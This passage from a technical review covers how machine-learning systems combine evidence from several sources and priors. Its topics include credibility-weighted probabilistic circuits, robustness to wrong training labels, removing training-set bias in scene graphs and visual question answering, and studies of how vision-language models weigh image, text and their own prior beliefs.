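In the real rooms, the full method raised the score for windows from 11.7 to 31.4 but lowered the score for televisions from 31.9 to 12.6. In Morilla-Cabello and colleagues' ablation, weighting by disagreement alone lowered the television score to 14.1, which suggests that the weighting caused the drop. This may be because the runs agreed on a wrong answer for many screens. All 32 runs come from the same trained network, so they can share errors learned in training without disagreeing.

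#### Measuring each source's credibility

Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits*, learn the reliability of each source from labelled cases. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution. It can calculate exactly what the combined prediction would be if one source were missing. They define a source's credibility as the distance between the predictions with and without it:

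credibility of source j = KL( P(answer | all sources) ‖ P(answer | all sources except j) )

KL divergence is the same measure of distance between distributions as in the PAC-Bayes bound. Dividing each source's credibility by the total gives weights that add up to one. The system can then average the sources' predictions with these weights, or use the circuit's own prediction directly.

The credibility score measures a source's influence, not its accuracy. A source that is confidently wrong has a lot of influence unless the circuit has learned from labelled cases to discount it. Sidheekh and colleagues prove a lower bound on expected credibility and conclude that a noisier source always gets less, but the bound doesn't show this. It is minus an entropy that can't be negative under the theorem's conditions, so it is never above zero, and credibility is a KL distance, which is never below zero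 anyway. Better support comes from their experiment with spoken digits, where adding noise to the audio predictions lowered the measured credibility of the audio and raised that of the images.

Their robustness test used ten bird species, with an image and a text description as the two sources. They replaced part of one source's prediction with random probabilities:

noisy prediction = λ × prediction + (1 − λ) × random probabilities

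As λ fell, F1 and AUC declined least for the credibility-aware methods. But the noise was added to the finished prediction, whereas a real blurred photograph would push the network towards species that look alike. The test set had only 120 images, so a change of one percentage point in accuracy is about one image.

On clean data, the credibility-weighted average was the most accurate of six methods on three of four data sets, including the bird data set. The circuit's direct prediction was less dependable. On a set of indoor scenes with 795 training examples, its accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 68.5% for the credibility-weighted average and 66.7% for noisy-or, which has no parameters to fit. Sidheekh and colleagues attribute the circuit's low accuracy to overfitting.

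#### Setting the weights case by case

The 2024 circuit takes only the sources' predictions as input, so it can't use the fact that a photograph is dark. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to set the circuit's weights for each case from the inputs themselves.

One test compared the old and new circuits on digits that are both written and spoken. In 70% of the training examples of 1, 5 and 8, the image was swapped for one of another digit, and in 70% of those of 0, 6 and 7, the audio was swapped in the same way. With no swaps in the test set, both circuits were about 99% accurate. When every test example of those six digits had a swap, the old circuit's accuracy fell to 70.1%, while the new one's was 99.6%.

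The 70% is about what a system would score if it always preferred the same source. It would be right on the four digits that had no swaps and on about three of the other six.

The 99.6% is harder to interpret because the swaps reveal part of the answer. Swapped images occur only for 1, 5 and 8, so a system that detects one has narrowed ten digits to three. This may explain why the new circuit became slightly more accurate as the conflict increased. On indoor scenes, with colour and depth images as the sources, one version's accuracy rose from 55.9% without conflict to 64.2% at full conflict. Tenali and colleagues suggest instead that the added noise disrupts an existing bias towards one source. They acknowledge that the corruption is artificial and tied to the class. Real blur doesn't depend on the species, so detecting it wouldn't narrow down the answer.

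The new circuit also needs every source to be present, unlike the old one. The test doesn't cover unexpected failures, because training included the same kind of swap. This gap matters because Tian and colleagues' learned fusion collapsed when a camera went black.

*Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) later tested language models and found much less benefit. Its experts were all one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to act as a specialist in medicine, physics or computer science. On multiple-choice questions in these fields, setting the weights for each question gave an accuracy of 66.54%, the same as fixed weights. Always using the specialist that matched the question gave only 67.16%. The benefit was clearer in calibration, where a version of the question-by-question method had the lowest error.

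Shared errors are a likely reason. The three specialists have the same training and parameters, so a fact missing from one is probably missing from all of them, and better weights can help only when their answers differ.

### Wrong training labels

Wrong labels change what a network's output means. Suppose labellers swap the two toads' names in a fraction ρ of cases, at random. If the correct probability of a European toad is p, a well-trained network returns the probability that a labeller would write "European":

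q = p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ

Solving for p gives

p = (q − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

If 20% of labels are flipped (ρ = 0.2) and the correct probability of a European toad is p = 0.9, the network returns 0.74. At the pond where the map favours the spiny toad by 9:1, combining the network's output with the map without correcting for label noise gives the European toad a probability of 0.24 instead of the correct 0.5. Random label noise therefore makes a network underconfident and gives the map too much weight. Calibrating the network on held-out examples would fix this only if their labels are clean.

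Few experiments vary the share of wrong labels both with and without a knowledge prior. The clearest of these build the knowledge into training, so they test the prior at the feature level and not in late fusion.

#### Adding digits with wrong sums

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) trains networks on pairs of handwritten digits. The label is only the sum of each pair, such as 8 for a 3 and a 5. The baseline network predicts the sum directly from the two images. DeepProbLog, a system that joins neural networks with logical rules, uses a network to recognize each digit and a rule to add them. In the noisy versions, a random number from 0 to 18 replaces a fraction of the training sums. The table shows accuracy on clean test data, in percent:

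| Share of sums replaced | Baseline | With the addition rule | With the rule and a noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| 40% | 82.5 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| 60% | 52.7 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 46.4 | 73.2 |
| 100% | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

With 60% of the sums replaced, the rule kept accuracy above 90% while the baseline fell to 52.7%. The rule works because every image of a 3 has to count as a 3 in every pair, so a wrong sum conflicts with many other sums. Part of the advantage is that the rule needs fewer useful examples, and wrong labels leave fewer of them. With only 3,000 clean examples, the rule reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for the baseline.

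The noise model is another robust mixture. If ε is the share of replaced sums,

P(label) = (1 − ε) × P(label is the sum of the digits) + ε / 19

Suppose ε, the share of labels replaced at random, is 0.4. If the digit network gives the written sum a probability of 0.001, the label is 97% likely to be a random replacement, and training mostly ignores it. If the network gives the sum a probability of 0.9, the chance that it is a replacement is 4%. ε doesn't have to be specified in advance, because the system can estimate it. When 40% of the sums had been replaced, its estimate was 41.5%.

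The addition rule exposes random replacements more easily than any other kind of error, but it can't correct a consistent misreading of digits because it contains no information about their shapes. If a labeller reads every 7 as a 1 and adds correctly, all the sums fit the rule with 7s counted as 1s, and the network would learn to read 7s as 1s.

*Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) corrupts the labels of groups of examples and tests whether a system can still infer which rule produced them. The system tolerated noise up to a point, then failed abruptly once the labels were misleading on balance. The paper also notes that some corrupted labels are hard to reject because a multiplication rule can easily explain them.

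#### Rules about parts of objects

*Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) describes a network that is rewarded in training for satisfying rules about parts and wholes as well as for matching the labels on photographs. For example, a tail can be part of a cat, but a cat can't be part of a tail. The rules come from WordNet, a dictionary database, so labelling errors in the photographs don't affect them.

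When the labels of 10% to 40% of the objects in the training photographs were changed, and the part-of label was reversed for the same share of pairs, accuracy fell less with the rules than without them. The gap grew with the noise. This result was reported only for indoor objects, which were the favourable case. With clean labels, the system with rules had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.800 on indoor objects, compared with 0.756 for Fast R-CNN, the object detector whose output it used. Fast R-CNN was ahead by 0.050 on animals and 0.037 on vehicles.

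A language model can also help to find wrong labels, because it wasn't trained on them. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) combines smaller networks with a language model to classify text, and reports that this outperformed other noise-handling methods with 20% and 40% of the labels wrong. The method still performed well when the errors depended on the text, which the paper describes as harder than its other artificial noise. But a language model may misclassify the same texts that people do, and its errors on those texts would match the wrong labels.

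### Training sets that don't match the place of use

A prior estimated from counts in the training set has the same biases as that set, and an ordinary test may then give biased predictions higher scores. Research has shown this with scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph and the relations between them, such as "man riding horse".

In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2018) tested a baseline that makes little use of the image to predict how two detected objects are related. Given the objects' names, it returns the relation that most often joined them in the training set. This gave an average relative improvement of 3.6% over the best previous systems. The result, like that of Baier and colleagues' triple prior, shows that relations are quite predictable from the objects.

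But the usual score is recall over all relations, and a few common relations dominate it. Suppose that in 1,000 photographs of a man and a bench, labellers wrote "on" 900 times and "sitting on" 100 times. A system that always answers "on" has a recall of 90%. Its recall is 100% for "on" and 0% for "sitting on", so its mean recall, which is the average across relations, is 50%. A system that gets 70% of each relation right scores 70% on both measures, so it ranks lower on recall but higher on mean recall.

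The labels are also biased. A man sitting on a bench can correctly be labelled "sitting on" it or just "on" it, and labellers who choose the vaguer term do so in the test set as well. A prior that reproduces this habit therefore raises recall without describing the scene any better.

Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, remove the prior that a trained network has absorbed. They run the network twice, once normally and once with the visual features wiped out but the object names kept. The second run shows what the network would answer from the names alone. They subtract its scores from those of the first run:

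corrected score = score with the image − score without the visual features

Meng and colleagues' speech method does almost the same thing when it silences the audio to estimate the internal language model. On Zellers and colleagues' network, with the correct objects given, the subtraction raised mean recall in the top 50 from about 15% to about 25%, but lowered ordinary recall from about 66% to 46%. Which result is better depends on where the system will be used. The absorbed prior is useful if common relations are as common there as in training. Otherwise it needs to be removed, and a prior from the new setting could replace it.

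#### Multiplying a bias in, then taking it out

A network can also avoid absorbing the bias in the first place. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that sees only the bias. For questions about photographs, it might see the question but not the picture, and learn that bananas are usually yellow. They then train the main network through the product of the two:

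training prediction ∝ main network × bias-only model

At test time they drop the bias-only model and use the main network alone.

Multiplying the two predictions changes how much each example affects training. At the start, when the main network's prediction is uniform, the product equals the bias-only prediction. If that prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the training signal for that answer is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the photograph shows a green banana and the bias-only probability of "green" is 0.05, the signal is 0.95. The green banana therefore has nearly ten times as much effect, and the main network has to learn from the pixels what the bias can't explain.

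Clark and colleagues report a gain of 12 points on a visual question set whose common answers differ between training and test, and 9 points on a reading test with deliberately misleading sentences. The method requires someone to identify the bias beforehand. Like other methods that multiply predictions, it also assumes that the bias and the remaining evidence are conditionally independent. If yellow bananas are as common where the system will be used as in the training data, removing the bias discards useful knowledge.

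*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to class frequencies. It adds the logarithm of each class's training frequency to the scores during training but not at prediction. The network therefore learns scores that exclude the training prior, so there is no need to divide it out later.

The gains on visual questions may be less impressive than they look. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that many methods for the changed-answer test exploited the test's design. Because common training answers are rare in the test set, a method can score well just by avoiding them. Even random answers beat the best published systems on some types of question. A fair test would include several answer mixes that developers hadn't seen.

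### When the knowledge is wrong

A prior cannot protect a system from errors in the prior itself. These errors may be quirks of a face database, wrong types in a knowledge graph or mistakes that a language model repeats in every answer, and the evidence has to outweigh them.

Incorrect prior knowledge can also increase errors when it is written into a language model's prompt. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (December 2025), Ma, Wang and Fountas asked models to estimate quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths. Some prompts added that the previous ten values had fallen within a certain range, and the models' errors increased when that range was deliberately wrong. With late fusion, an engineer can at least limit how much such a range affects the result, whereas the model determines this when the range is in a prompt.

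### Do large models already weigh the evidence?

If a large model already combines its input well with knowledge from its training, adding an outside prior might be unnecessary or might count the same knowledge twice. Ma and colleagues tested whether models do this, using nine from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

Three of the tasks came as text, as an image or as both. If the text and image estimates are unbiased and have independent errors, the best weighted average weights each by its precision, as in the regression update. For example, if the typical error is 0.02 for the text estimate and 0.20 for the image estimate, the image should get a weight of about 1%. Giving it 10% raises the typical error of the combination to 0.027, compared with 0.02 for the text alone.

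Many models gave blurred images less weight when comparing lines. More accurate models generally adapted their weighting more sensibly, but GPT-5 Mini was an exception. It was almost perfect at estimating distances in a maze from text, but it gave the image too much weight when it had both. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers, which suggests that it combined the information in a more complex way.

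#### A formula for conflicts between text and image

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, looked inside four small open models for the rule for combining evidence. They gave each model a question with a photograph and a passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. They blurred the photograph and replaced words in the passage in steps, testing every combination of blur and replacement levels.

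They also asked each question with only the text, with only the image and with neither. The last of these gives the model's own prior, π. Subtracting π from the log-odds of the first two gives the evidence from the text, e_T, and from the image, e_V. They then tried to predict the log-odds when the model had both:

combined log-odds = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π

With both weights equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule for conditionally independent sources. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted new cases where both were. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each rule explains:

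| Model | Follow the more confident source | Bayes' rule with weights of 1 | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The models blend the sources instead of picking one, and the blend is close to a weighted log pool. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other improved R² by at most 0.001. The fitted weights also worked almost unchanged when Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image and weakened the text in a different way.

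The weights differ from those given by Bayes' rule and vary between models. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text evidence about 0.6 times as much weight as image evidence. They could still follow the text, because a passage that states the answer is stronger evidence than a picture the model has to interpret.

When Barua and colleagues let the weight on the prior π vary, three of the four models used π at close to full strength. In the fourth, Qwen3.5, the weight was between 0.53 and 0.66. This is the most useful result for late fusion because it means that these models' outputs already include their prior beliefs, much as a classifier's output includes the training frequencies.

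#### When the image contradicts what the model expects

Barua and colleagues didn't vary the prior itself. In *Believing Is Seeing* (November 2026), Vankadaru and DuTell tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict what a model would expect, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept only pictures for which the model gave the expected answer when it saw no image. With a clear image, the models' answers matched the picture in 64% to 82% of cases.

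Vankadaru and DuTell predicted these decisions from the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × prior strength + c

Both effects had the expected direction in all eleven models, and in ten of them both were clearly different from zero. The effects were additive, with no consistent interaction, as Bayes' rule would suggest. The strongest blur, applied to images at the size the model receives, lowered the image's success rate by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak or strong.

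Blurring the full-size photograph had almost no effect on some models because their software first shrinks the image, which removes most of the blur. A robustness test that doesn't account for this would make a model look more robust than it is.

The formula explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in individual decisions, far less than Barua and colleagues' R² of 0.69 to 0.86. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Barua and colleagues measured how strongly each image supported its answer, while Vankadaru and DuTell used only the amount of blur or noise, which doesn't capture how recognizable the eagle was to begin with. Barua and colleagues also predicted a continuous score rather than a yes-or-no outcome. Given the low figure, we can't tell from blur and prior strength which answers will be wrong, but it doesn't show that the models combine evidence badly.

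Most of the evidence came from the contradicting object. In strongly blurred pictures, restoring only that object raised the image's success rate by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested. Sharpening it in an already clear picture didn't help. Three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also relied less on the image as it became less clear.

#### Adding an outside prior to such a model

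These results suggest treating a vision-language model like a speech recogniser with an internal language model. Write s for its log-odds with the image, π for its log-odds without it, and κ for the log-odds from an outside source. A sensible combination is

s − γπ + λκ

Here γ is the strength with which the model uses its own prior, and λ is the weight on the outside one.

Suppose a model favours the parrot by 9:1 without the picture and the eagle by 2:1 with it. At γ = 1, the picture's evidence favours the eagle by 18:1. Suppose a knowledge source also gives 9:1 odds that a pirate's bird is a parrot. Counting that knowledge once gives 2:1 for the eagle. Multiplying it into the model's output counts it twice and gives 9:2 for the parrot, so the outside prior turns a correct answer into a wrong one without adding any information.

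If the model uses its prior at a strength of only 0.6, as Qwen3.5 roughly does, the evidence from the picture is about 7.5:1 instead of 18:1, so subtracting the whole prior would overcorrect. Both γ and λ therefore need fitting on labelled cases, separately for each model and kind of question, since Barua and colleagues' weights varied between models. None of the three studies tests this correction.

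It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. For the three commercial models, Vankadaru and DuTell used prior strengths measured on the open models. When only written answers are available, asking the question without the image still shows the model's default answer. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest using this to flag questions on which the model is likely to ignore the image.

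An outside prior helps most when it contains information the model lacks. A range map provided such information to the decision models that couldn't use typed coordinates. General knowledge, such as which bird sits on a pirate's shoulder, is probably in the model already, and an outside source that learned it from similar text will tend to be wrong about the same pictures as the model.
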